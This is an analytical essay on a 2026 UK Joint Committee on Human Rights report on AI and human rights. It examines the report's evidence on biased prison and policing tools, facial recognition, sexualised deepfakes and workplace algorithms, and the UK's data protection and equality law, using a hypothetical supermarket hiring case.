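# The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights on AI Regulation: Whether Any Country's Rules Are Fit for Purpose

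## The committee, its report and what it said about every country

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that British law does not adequately protect people when artificial intelligence (AI) systems threaten their human rights. The committee, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, asked the government for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went much further the same day, saying that "nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and regulatory approach ..."

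The words are Sobel's own, from the chair's comment in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the press release issued with the report. Neither the report's summary nor its introduction contains the sentence or any claim as broad. The closest line in the summary is a warning that governments "risk being left behind" by the pace of the technology, which is a concern about the future rather than a judgement on every country's law.

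The contents list shows no chapter that compares countries. The five chapters cover what AI is, the human rights issues it raises, the UK's legal framework, the problems with existing protections, and what to do about them. Two headings cover international matters. One is for a Council of Europe treaty on AI, and the other, "International nature of issue", starts on page 56 and ends by page 58. The committee's stated aim was to find out whether existing law was "sufficient to protect human rights in the UK". It was fairly favourable about the European Union's AI Act, the one foreign law on which its view is on record in some detail. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes it as writing that the Act "may provide a useful point of departure" for one of the duties it wants in Britain. This is much milder than Sobel's account but doesn't contradict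 it, since a law can be a good place to start and still be inadequate.

Some press coverage blurred the difference between the chair's claim and the committee's findings. *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an opinion piece TechRadar published the following day, has Sobel's sentence as the first half of its headline and "Britain's lawmakers" as the subject of the second. A reader could easily conclude that Parliament had reviewed the world's AI laws and found them all inadequate, when it had reviewed only Britain's. Sobel may still be right about other countries, but the committee's inquiry was not designed to establish that, and checking the claim would require examining their rules.

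Sobel did not define "fit for purpose" either. Given the committee's subject, he probably means that a country's rules are adequate to prevent AI from violating people's rights and to give people redress when it does. In the same comment he asked for regulation that is proportionate and aimed at the greatest risks, so the strictest law would not necessarily be the best by his standard. His claim covers every country, so a single country with adequate rules would refute it.

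### What the committee is and what it can do

The committee has twelve members, six from each House. At the time of the report, six were from Labour, the governing party, three were Conservatives, two were Liberal Democrats and one was a crossbencher, a peer who sits with no party. Its remit dates from 2001, and the current Commons rule setting it out is the House of Commons' *Human Rights (Joint Committee)* (2022). Under that rule the committee considers "matters relating to human rights in the United Kingdom", so it has no particular brief to assess other countries. It also examines remedial orders, which ministers use to amend legislation that breaches human rights. According to Refworld's *United Kingdom* entry on the committee, it scrutinises every government bill and picks out those with significant consequences for rights.

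The Joint Committee on Human Rights protects residents whether or not they are British, its chair told the first witnesses in its AI inquiry, according to the committee's transcript. The committee cannot take up individual cases, but someone who thinks she unfairly lost out on a job because of software can send it evidence of a general problem.

The committee can send for people, papers and records, appoint specialist advisers, and report to both Houses. It cannot change the law or order ministers to act, and its recommendations do not bind the government. By convention, the government replies to its reports within two months. Lord Bassam of Brighton, answering in Parliament for an earlier government, said this target also applied to joint committees unless the committee agreed to a longer timetable.

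In June 2026, an MP complained in the Commons that the health department was two months late in answering a report on cosmetic procedures. The Deputy Speaker replied that a department that cannot meet the convention's deadline should explain itself to the committee, but that she had no power to compel a response (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2026). The two-month deadline for answering the AI report passed on 14 November 2026 without any commitments from ministers, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

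### How the committee made the report

The committee announced its inquiry on 25 July 2025. Gillie's *Parliamentary Inquiry Launched on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon, sets out the three parts of the terms of reference. The first was how AI affects rights such as privacy, protection from discrimination and access to a remedy. The second was whether the UK's existing framework is good enough. The third was what future legislation might need, and it ended with what could be learned from other jurisdictions. The committee excluded social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms, according to Wiggin's *Inquiry launched into AI and human rights*, although the finished report covers deepfake sexualised images of women and girls.

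People had six weeks, until 5 September 2025, to send in evidence, and the committee received over 70 written submissions. It then held ten oral evidence sessions with academics, campaigners, lawyers, entrepreneurs, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham who works across law, ethics and computer science.

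The inquiry page of the Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the witnesses at the later sessions. Google's head of human rights appeared on 21 January 2026. Three British regulators appeared on 4 February: Ofcom, which covers communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office, which covers data protection; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Executives from Meta and Microsoft appeared on 25 February, followed by the minister, Kanishka Narayan. None of the ten people who gave evidence on AI between mid-January and the end of February represented a foreign government or regulator.

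More than six months then passed before the committee agreed its text on 9 September. In that time Britain got a new prime minister, who promoted Narayan and had him attend Cabinet. The committee cited his staying on as a reason to think its evidence was still relevant, but conceded that there had been "many high-profile developments" since it stopped taking evidence. The delay is a real weakness because AI changes so quickly. It probably affects the findings about gaps in British law less than any claims about the technology itself, since Britain still had no dedicated AI Act when the report was published.

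The chair also changed. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' transcript of the 4 February hearing, Lord Alton of Liverpool is the chair and Sobel is an ordinary member. As Rijo notes, Lord Alton also chaired the September meeting at which ten members agreed the report. The committee instructed Sobel to present it to the Commons. The report has 233 paragraphs and ends with 59 numbered findings, of which 39 are conclusions and 20 are recommendations to the government.

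### Developers, deployers and the AI lifecycle

Much of the committee's argument is about which organisations in a chain should have to prevent harm. Suppose, for example, that a supermarket has thousands of applicants for a few dozen jobs and buys software to rank them. The small firm that sells the software made it by adapting a large technology company's general AI model to read CVs.

The large company's product is a foundation model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights uses the term for a model that has learned from a very large amount of data, can do many different tasks, and can be built into many other products. The committee contrasts foundation models with task-specific systems, which do a single job. The same foundation model that ranks the supermarket's applicants might draft letters for a council or answer questions from a bank's customers.

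The large company is a developer because it designs and trains the model, and the software firm is also a developer because it designs the ranking product. The supermarket is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The applicant has no say in any of this and may not know the software exists.

The AI lifecycle consists of design, training, testing, release, use and monitoring, and things can go wrong at any stage. The large company may have trained its model on text in which managers are nearly always men. The software firm may have tested the ranking only on CVs from British schools. The supermarket may tell its staff to read only the top fifty applications, and then never check who keeps being ranked at the bottom. The supermarket can fix its own mistake, but it has no practical way to fix the large company's, because it did not choose the training data and most likely cannot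 inspect it.

The committee objects to rules that apply mostly at the point of use because, in its view, they give large technology companies "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who tend to have less power and fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. One could reply that a supermarket that uses software to sort job applicants chose to do so, and that nobody else in the chain knows its applicants or its jobs. The committee would give duties to everyone in the chain according to their role, so the supermarket would still have duties of its own.

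Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. If the supermarket uses the same foundation model to plan the staff summer party, there is little risk to anyone's rights. Social event planning is one of the low-risk uses that Rijo quotes from the report, along with shopping and simple administrative tasks. Ranking job applicants can shut people out of work, possibly because of their sex or race, so a risk-based law would set much stricter requirements for it.

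However, the party and the ranking of job applications use the same model, and the company that trained it may not have planned for either use. A law that grades risk only by use will tend to leave that company unregulated, while grading risk only by model means treating both uses alike. The committee wants heavier obligations for both higher-risk systems and higher-risk models.

### Five questions for any country's rules

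The committee published no formal test of whether a country's rules are fit for purpose. It did complain in some detail about British law, and five questions follow from those complaints that one can put to any regime:

1. Do legal duties reach developers as well as deployers?
2. Can a regulator test a system before release, and block it if the risk is unacceptable?
3. Do organisations have to tell people when they use AI on them?
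4. Can people who suffer harm get redress?
5. Is one body responsible for the whole?

In its press release, the Joint Committee on Human Rights says that UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly at the point of deployment, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. It also says that regulators lack the power to evaluate systems before release or to stop a release, and that developers deal with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, only if they choose to. According to the committee, people get too little information about how AI is used in decisions about them and lack effective ways to challenge those decisions. The committee also finds the law fragmented and hard to navigate, and wants a single independent body to bring oversight together.

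The answer to the second question need not be yes for every piece of software, even under a good regime. The committee wants prior approval only for systems with a high risk of harming rights, and a country should not be marked down because no official inspects its party-planning software. The question concerns the ranking software and similar systems.

The third and fourth questions depend on each other. The rejected applicant has a right to an effective remedy, which means she can challenge a violation of her rights and have it corrected. If nobody tells her that software ranked her CV, she has no reason to suspect a violation. But telling her is not enough if the supermarket blames the software firm, the firm blames the model, and no court or regulator can establish what went wrong.

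The fifth question seems the weakest test. The first four are about whether somebody has a duty, a power or a right, and it is hard to see how people could be well protected without most of these. The fifth is about how a state arranges its offices. Several regulators that work well together might serve the applicant better than a single one with no money, and a country that fails only on this point could reasonably argue that Sobel was wrong about it. The question belongs on the list because the committee cares a great deal about it. The committee complained that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation in Britain, and that gaps in regulation leave people unprotected.

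The questions come from complaints about Britain, so Britain is bound to do badly on them, and its score adds little to what the committee has already found. They are more useful for other countries, which the committee was not considering when it made the complaints. But a country can get a yes for rules that do not help the supermarket's applicant, such as a duty that the legislature has passed but that is not yet in force, or a power to block systems that the regulator lacks the staff to use.

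## The rights the committee found at risk

The committee's argument for new law starts from its finding that AI presents "novel and serious human rights risks". It concentrated on three rights: equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. Privacy International's *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025) lists other rights that AI can affect, including freedom of expression, peaceful assembly, education, social security, health and fair working conditions.

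In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights lists four uses of AI that it heard about. People use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images) that sexualise women and girls. Prisons use it to profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Employers use it to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. AI is also used to scan people's faces in public places without their consent.

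The evidence for these four is very uneven. Official bodies have tested police facial recognition and assessed one of the prison tools. The evidence on deepfakes consists of an advocacy group's count and a European court judgment on a similar kind of abuse. The evidence on workplaces consists of statements by witnesses and unions. Much of the detail on deepfakes, facial recognition and workers comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), a series of hearing transcripts that witnesses had not yet had the chance to correct.

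All three rights appear in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. Article 14 bars discrimination on grounds such as sex, race and religion, but only in connection with another Convention right. The Equality Act 2010 has no such condition. It also covers indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everybody when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. This matters for AI because software rarely contains an explicit rule about race.

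Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 add rules on how public and private organisations handle personal data.

Article 13 entitles people to an effective remedy when someone violates their Convention rights. The Human Rights Act 1998 brought most of the Convention into British law, but Parliament left Article 13 out because it believed the Act itself supplied the remedy by letting people take public bodies to court. The Human Rights Act does not apply to private companies, as Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Equality Act does apply to employers and service providers.

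### How a biased record becomes a biased decision

A machine learning algorithm builds a model from patterns in existing data, and an organisation then applies the model to new people. Suppose residents of two districts commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and record twice as many offences there. A model trained on those records will rate people in the first district as roughly twice as risky. Senior officers then send more patrols there, the patrols record more offences, and developers train the next version of the model on those too. tèmítópé lasade-anderson, who runs the anti-discrimination charity Glitch, described this loop at a hearing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

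Nobody enters anyone's race in this example, but if more Black people live in the first district, Black people will get higher scores on average because postcode stands in for race. The Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, calls such data points proxy variables. It argues that deleting race from the data does not remove the bias and can make unequal outcomes more likely.

Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights a real example of a proxy. Durham police built a tool to predict reoffending, and officers used its scores when deciding whether to prosecute people or put them on a rehabilitation programme. Her group found that postcode carried significant weight in the scores.

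The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias. David Leslie, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people make this choice and that it needs scrutiny. For example, prison and probation staff in England and Wales use a score that predicts proven reoffending. Two men who behave identically after release may have different chances of a proven offence if the police watch one of them more closely.

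A developer could correct for the patrols in the two districts if she knew how heavily the police patrolled each, but crime records usually don't include this. Lasade-Anderson thinks cleaning up datasets is "simply not good enough" because it doesn't address the underlying inequality, and the committee seems to have taken a similar view of the danger. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the committee as writing that AI systems "further entrench and compound discrimination". The mechanism makes this plausible for many systems, but a particular system has to be measured to know whether it discriminates.

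### Prisoners and their security categories

The prison service's Digital Categorisation Service uses law enforcement data to recommend a security category for a new prisoner, which affects where he lives and how he progresses through his sentence. Staff can accept or override the recommendation. The service also draws on a second tool, the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which uses a prisoner's age, time in custody and record of violence there to estimate how many violent incidents he is likely to be involved in over the next year. According to official figures cited by the Prison Reform Trust, the estimator supports about 50,000 categorisation and 83,000 recategorisation decisions a year.

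These tools are fairly simple statistical models, which the Ministry of Justice counts as "non-generative AI".

Black, Asian and minority ethnic men and Muslim men are over-represented in prison, and more so in the higher security categories. In a 2019 equality assessment, the prison service found that disproportionality had risen slightly in the prisons that piloted the categorisation tool. After allowing for factors such as where those prisons were, it concluded that the tool did not appear to be the cause but had not reduced the disproportionality either.

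This is the best evidence on the prison case, and it only partly supports the committee. It shows that a racial disparity persists when staff use the tool, but not that the tool creates one. However, the comparison was with decisions staff made without the tool. The trust, drawing on academic work by Zilka and colleagues, points out that if those decisions were unfair, a tool that reproduces them is also unfair. It suspects that the disparity comes from security intelligence about minority ethnic and Muslim men, which may reflect bias and which prisoners cannot effectively challenge. The assessment did not settle that question.

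Less is known about the estimator. The official record mentions "a thorough model bias evaluation" but, as the trust complains, includes none of the analysis or results, so outsiders cannot check the department's claim.

### Faces in public places

Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI can threaten privacy when an organisation collects data, processes it, or acts on the result. Facial recognition involves all three. Her example of collection was Clearview AI, which sold its services to police forces. The company gathered photographs that people had posted on social media for their friends and used them to make those people identifiable.

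In live facial recognition, a police camera films passers-by. Software converts each face into a set of measurements, compares it with the faces on a watchlist, and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold the police have chosen, officers get an alert and may stop the person. With a higher threshold, they stop fewer innocent people but miss more of the people they want. Police also use retrospective facial recognition to search for a face from existing footage or a photograph.

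Carlo estimated from police figures that forces scanned around 3 million people between the start of 2025 and late October. Fewer than one scan in a thousand led to a positive identification and an arrest. This is a campaign group's estimate, and it may count people who walked past twice. Nearly everyone who wasn't arrested was not on a watchlist, so the low arrest rate is not an error rate. The rate matters for Article 8 because it shows how many people the police scan for each arrest, and an interference with privacy must be proportionate to what it achieves.

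The evidence on accuracy has changed over time. Carlo said that in one early year at the Notting Hill Carnival, 99 of the system's roughly 100 alerts were wrong. The Metropolitan Police later commissioned testing with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Carlo said the resulting report found that, at a certain threshold, the differences between ethnic groups were no longer statistically significant. She accepted that the force's algorithm now makes far fewer mistakes, but objected that the trial was very small.

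Her objection has some merit. "Not statistically significant" means that the testers could not distinguish a difference from chance, and a small trial could easily miss a real one. The result also holds only at that threshold, so a police force using a lower one could not rely on it. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project that gave written evidence, recommended continuing to evaluate AI technically in the setting where people use it, especially where the stakes are high.

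Retrospective searches look worse, based on what Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the legal charity JUSTICE, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025. She said the Home Office had just released test evidence on algorithms that police had used for over a year, and that the algorithms were 100 times more inaccurate for Black women than for white women. If she is right, this is the strongest measured evidence of racial bias in any of the four cases. But she gave only the ratio, and 100 times a tiny error rate could still be small. Working out how many women the police had wrongly matched would require the underlying rates.

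Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a suspect in a city he had never visited, according to Liberty's *The harms are here* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report* describes an investigation by Liberty and The Times that found 1,600 instances of images of children aged 12 to 18 on facial recognition watchlists. The committee raised this with the Home Secretary.

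In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by Ed Bridges, with Liberty's support, that South Wales Police had breached Article 8. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges also held that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial or sex bias, though they did not find that the software was biased. The court therefore upheld the privacy complaint, but the evidence on discrimination depends on which algorithm the police use and at what setting.

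### Sexualised deepfakes

Deepfakes differ from the other cases because a private individual usually does the harm. He uploads an ordinary photograph of a woman to an app, which generates a nude or sexually explicit picture with her face. He can then post it, or threaten to. The app's developer makes this possible for anyone who wants to do it.

Lasade-Anderson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights figures from #MyImageMyChoice, an advocacy group. Of the deepfakes the group found online, 98% were sexually explicit and 99% depicted women. She also reported a 17,000% increase in new deepfake images between 2019 and 2023, but did not give the starting number, which heavily affects a percentage that large. The shares are more informative, and the gap between the sexes is so wide that it would remain even if the counts were considerably wrong. But the shares cover only the images the group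 found, and don't show how many women have been victims or how many were under 18.

In *Volodina v Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights treated online abuse involving intimate images as a violation of Article 8. The woman's former partner had published real photographs of her, so the judgment covers deepfakes only by analogy. The analogy seems legally sound to me, because the humiliation and loss of control are much the same whether or not the picture is real. Glitch argues that deepfake abuse also breaches Article 3, which prohibits inhuman or degrading treatment.

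British regulators already treat the problem partly as one of privacy. In February 2026, Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's investigation into X over Grok, the platform's AI system, would consider whether the company had taken proper account of people's privacy rights.

### Workers, and the right to a remedy

Suppose the supermarket's warehouse records how long each worker's scanner is idle and sends managers the names of those with the most idle time. A woman who stopped to help an injured colleague looks the same in the data as a man who went outside to smoke. If her manager treats her appearance on the list as proof of misconduct, she faces a disciplinary hearing over a number that doesn't show why she stopped. Workers who need more breaks because of a disability or pregnancy would appear on the list more often, so using it this way could also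 be discriminatory.

Something similar may well happen in Britain, but the committee's summary does not name any employers or give the number of workers affected. Pirlot de Corbion said that employers in the gig economy use data and algorithms to rate workers, set their pay and even decide whether to give them a job. Leslie described systems that analyse how attentive and enthusiastic employees are, and warned that surveillance can limit what people feel free to do. The TUC (2026), the federation of British trade unions, listed opaque algorithms among the risks to workers in a submission that July. The committee had held a session on AI and surveillance at work during an earlier inquiry.

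All of this makes the committee's claim believable, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Measuring that would require employers' records of whom their software flagged and how many of the flags were justified, and few employers have much reason to publish them.

Like the rejected job applicant, the worker may not know about the software. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a person under arrest cannot find out whether facial recognition contributed to the case against them.

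Even someone who knows that AI was used may not get an explanation. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that heart-tracing machines have suggested diagnoses to doctors since he qualified in 1998. Doctors train to understand those machines and remain responsible for the diagnosis. He said that nobody can explain explicitly how some AI systems reach their answers, and that he did not know how to assign responsibility in those cases.

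A decision can be opaque even when the technology behind it is simple. Carlo described the case of Sarah Meredith, a young woman who needed a liver transplant and was not getting an offer. She and her family found out through their own research that a scoring tool was being used and that her age counted against her. Carlo said the problem was that nobody had properly informed patients about the score and there was no appeals process. Better disclosure would have helped Meredith a great deal, but it would help less when a model's own developer can't explain it.

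Inaccurate records can also cause a challenge to fail. The Prison Reform Trust reports that prison staff copy inaccurate information from one risk assessment into the next, which makes the original error hard to trace and correct. A prisoner may successfully challenge one document and then find the same mistake in another. People seeking redress also face legal obstacles, including the cost.

### Speed and scale

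An official who misreads a file usually harms one person, and a colleague might have read it correctly. When a department runs every file through one model, an error in the model gives the same wrong answer to everyone whose circumstances trigger it, possibly before anyone notices. The rejected job applicant has a similar problem if every supermarket in town buys the same ranking software, because the same system will assess her wherever she applies.

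Stephenson gave the Joint Committee on Human Rights an example from the tax authority, HMRC, which tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, the person had not permanently left. Some had come home across the Irish land border, and others had never taken their flight. The fault she described was in the data rather than in a sophisticated model, but automation spread it to thousands of families, more than one careless official could have affected.

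Other examples need more careful interpretation. Carlo said that a benefits department algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for review, but she did not say how many it had flagged correctly. She also cited the A-level grading algorithm, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than they expected, though some of them may have expected too much. She described it as automated decision-making close to AI, not as AI itself. The committee considers similar systems in its discussion of the public sector. Rijo reports that it noted the use of AI to detect benefits fraud and predict crime.

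Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the committee, doubted that any of this was new in principle, since economists and other social scientists have long used statistics to predict behaviour. Lefley answered that software has a "veneer of neutrality", and that public bodies must judge individuals on their own circumstances rather than on generalisations about a group. Swayne had a point, as insurers have priced individuals by group statistics for generations. The biggest change is probably the cost, since police can afford to scan the face of everyone who enters Westminster station but, to use Carlo's comparison, could never have afforded to fingerprint them all.

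Using one model for many decisions also has an advantage, but only if someone monitors it. Testers can run thousands of cases through the model and correct a fault everywhere at once, which is impossible with the private prejudices of several hundred officials. The Prison Reform Trust accepts that digital categorisation makes consistent decisions more likely and monitoring easier.

### The benefits the committee acknowledged

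The committee accepts that AI can bring "real human rights benefits", and Sobel said these include improving how rights are protected. At the hearings, Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws, a Labour member, mentioned software that helps doctors diagnose rare diseases by bringing together symptoms that a single doctor might not connect. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK told the committee that language models can sometimes identify where a photograph was taken. This could help investigators locate a human rights abuse, but it could also expose the person who reported it anonymously.

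Lawyers saw some promise in AI for people who can't afford legal help. Louise Hooper, a barrister, was cautious. In December 2025 she told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that research had found error rates of 17% to 30% in even the best legal research software. Those figures predate the current generation of models.

Lord Sewell of Sanderstead challenged the committee's emphasis more directly. He said that police officers already profile people, and that accurate facial recognition might find offenders with less racial bias than an officer's instinct does. Carlo replied that accuracy was not the central issue, because the police would still be scanning everyone with few rules and little accountability. This reply addresses privacy but leaves his point about discrimination unanswered. Answering it would require comparing the software's errors with those officers make when they choose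 whom to stop, which none of the four witnesses who responded to him did.

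## Where UK law leaves people unprotected

Britain has no general AI law, but employers, councils and police forces still have to obey the ordinary law when they use software. The Joint Committee on Human Rights accepts that many existing laws may apply to AI systems, but calls the overall picture "patchy and confused".

### The laws that already apply

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits private employers, as well as public bodies, from discriminating on nine grounds, including race, sex, age and disability. An employer who rejects applicants using a biased tool is liable in much the same way as one who holds biased interviews, and not knowing about the bias is generally no defence.

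Public bodies, unlike private employers, have a further duty under section 149 of the Act, the public sector equality duty. Whenever they make decisions, including decisions to buy software, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. In the Bridges case, the manufacturer of the facial recognition software had declined, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data. The Court of Appeal thought this understandable, but held that it did not excuse South Wales Police from finding out whether the software was biased. The duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, so a council can comply by investigating a tool properly and still end up with one that works badly for some residents.

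Under the UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018, most duties belong to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. It must have a lawful reason for using the data, use it fairly, and tell the person about it. A "processor", such as a cloud company, handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. People can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can impose fines, and they can claim compensation from a controller or processor whose breach caused damage, according to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide the law firm wrote for London's councils.

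Data protection law does not define AI. It applies to any use of personal data, from a simple credit score to the most advanced model. The solicitor Ravi Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that other British statutes do define AI, but inconsistently.

The Human Rights Act 1998 binds only public authorities, so a job applicant can't use it to challenge a supermarket that rejects her, although a prisoner can use it to challenge the prison service. Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the state would be responsible if companies breached people's rights. At most, this gives the applicant a complaint against the government rather than the supermarket.

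Some sectors have their own rules. Manufacturers of diagnostic software that counts as a medical device must show that it meets safety requirements before they sell it, and self-driving vehicles need official authorisation. No similar rules cover software that ranks job applicants, and police forces have a great deal of freedom in how they use AI. Ellen Lefley said that the 43 territorial forces can each deploy AI in their own way and have no central capacity to test it on police data, so they often rely on the seller's claims about accuracy.

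### Before release

The committee's complaint that regulators cannot test or block AI systems before release is accurate for most of the uses that worried its members, though it overstates the problem for medicine and self-driving vehicles. Neither the firm that makes the supermarket's ranking software nor the company that trained the underlying foundation model has to show anyone that the software ranks women and men fairly before it goes on sale.

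However, data protection law applies directly to developers if they train a model on personal data or use applicants' CVs to improve their product. In 2024 the regulator, the ICO, audited several companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools already on the market and made almost 300 recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

The ICO can also order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully. In February 2024 it ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to monitor staff attendance at leisure centres where more than 2,000 people worked. The case counts against campaigners' claims that British regulators can do nothing about AI. But the ICO acted after the scanning had begun, and it addressed its order to the employer.

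A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since found a similar gap. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, lists ten weaknesses in how Britain handles AI safety, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment, the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release, and inadequate liability and redress. The MPs were mainly concerned with the most capable models and with dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Their report is good evidence that the powers are missing, but it offers much less evidence on whether their absence leads to discrimination.

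### Automated decisions since February 2026

The applicant's most specific protection comes from the rules on automated decision-making, which Parliament recently relaxed. Until February 2026, Article 22 of the UK GDPR prohibited organisations from leaving significant decisions about people entirely to software unless the decision was necessary for a contract with the person, UK law authorised it, or the person consented. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect, such as the refusal of a benefit, or affects someone to a similar degree. Burges Salmon notes that rejecting a job application outright is significant enough.

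The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the ICO describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now leave a significant decision to software on almost any lawful ground, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

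Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on special category data, which includes data about race, health, religion, union membership and sexual orientation. It does not include sex, age, postcodes or gaps in employment. If the supermarket's tool marks down CVs with long career breaks, it may reject many more women than men without using any special category data. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that data protection law does not cover such proxies. She is right that they don't trigger the stricter rules, but a postcode is still personal data, so the general safeguards still apply.

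Silkie Carlo said the 2025 Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections", Computer Weekly reported. Janis Wong of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, made the narrower criticism that organisations no longer need an individual's consent.

For a job applicant, "decimated" seems too strong. The old law already allowed automated decisions that were necessary for entering into a contract, and guidelines from European data protection regulators gave the example of an employer who has to sift tens of thousands of applications automatically. Applicants also kept their rights to an explanation and a human review under the new law. The effect is probably greater for decisions by public bodies, which can now rely on their public tasks to justify automated decisions that previously needed specific legal authority or consent.

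Evidence also suggests that employers neglected the old rules. Between March 2025 and January 2026, before the new articles took effect, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for its report *Recruitment rewired*. It found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without all the safeguards the law required. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so this doesn't show how common the problem is across Britain. If anything, I would expect employers with something to hide to be less likely to volunteer.

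### Why a "human in the loop" is not enough

The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. Employers can therefore avoid them by pointing to a manager in the process, which gives them a reason to describe their software as an aid to human judgement. According to DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers the ICO spoke to thought their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice the tools were making the decisions.

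Suppose 3,000 people apply to the supermarket, the software ranks them, and a manager reads the top 50 CVs and chooses whom to interview. The supermarket can truthfully say that a manager chose the shortlist, but the software rejected the other 2,950 applicants without anyone looking at their applications. The ICO expects employers who rely on human involvement to apply it consistently to every candidate at a given stage, and this supermarket does not.

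Giving the manager all 3,000 applications would not help much if she just approved the ranking. Even at ten seconds each, she would need more than eight hours and would learn almost nothing about any applicant. Under European guidelines cited by Shoosmiths, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An Austrian court considered whether an organisation had trained its staff to make independent assessments, and whether staff routinely scrutinised the results, kept records and discussed the outcome with the person concerned.

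The committee says that the "mere presence" of a human is not sufficient. The law already requires the human's involvement to be meaningful, but the 2025 Act gives little detail about what this means. The decision-maker must consider how far profiling produced the result. Ministers can make regulations saying that particular cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement, and could use this power to tighten the test or to let more decisions escape the safeguards. The ICO has consulted on guidance and must also produce a statutory code of practice, as the law firm Edwin Coe notes.

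A careful reviewer can also miss bias that is visible only across many cases. The manager could read the applicant's CV, see a four-year career break, and reasonably prefer someone with recent experience. Without statistics on everyone who applied, she could not know that the software had given low scores to most of the women with career breaks.

### What the rejected applicant can find out

Suppose the applicant is a woman who spent four years at home with her children and has just received a rejection email. Half of the 3,000 applicants were women, but only 12 of the 50 people shortlisted were. About 0.8% of the women were shortlisted, compared with about 2.5% of the men. She doesn't know these figures, or that the supermarket uses ranking software.

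The supermarket should have told her about the software and about her right to a human review. If it did not, she can ask for her personal data and should usually get a reply within a month. If software alone made the decision, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It would be more useful for her to learn that the tool gives weight to recent, continuous employment than that it compares applicants' skills with the job requirements.

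If the supermarket says a manager rejected her, she loses the specific right to an explanation of the logic. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people have no equivalent right to know when an organisation uses AI in a process that also involves a human. The applicant could still ask for a copy of her data, which might include her score, and dispute that the manager's involvement was meaningful. According to the employment law firm Littler, since 19 June 2026 she has also had a right to complain directly to the supermarket about a breach of data protection law.

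Even a full answer to her request would cover only her own data, not the other applicants' results, which are the best evidence of discrimination. Companies may also say that how a tool works is a trade secret. Hooper urged the committee not to be "hoodwinked" by this, because courts can already examine confidential material and people mainly need to know what goes into a system and whether anyone has tested the results.

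Until 2014, the Equality Act gave people a formal procedure for questioning an employer they suspected of discrimination, and a tribunal could hold a refusal or an evasive reply against the employer. Parliament abolished the procedure, though applicants can still write and ask. Restoring the procedure would be a much smaller reform than an AI Act and would help applicants with the hardest part of their claim.

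### What she has to prove, and against whom

Her best claim against the supermarket is for indirect sex discrimination. She would have to show that the supermarket used the same ranking method for everyone, that the method put women at a particular disadvantage, and that it put her at that disadvantage. The supermarket would then have to show that the method was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

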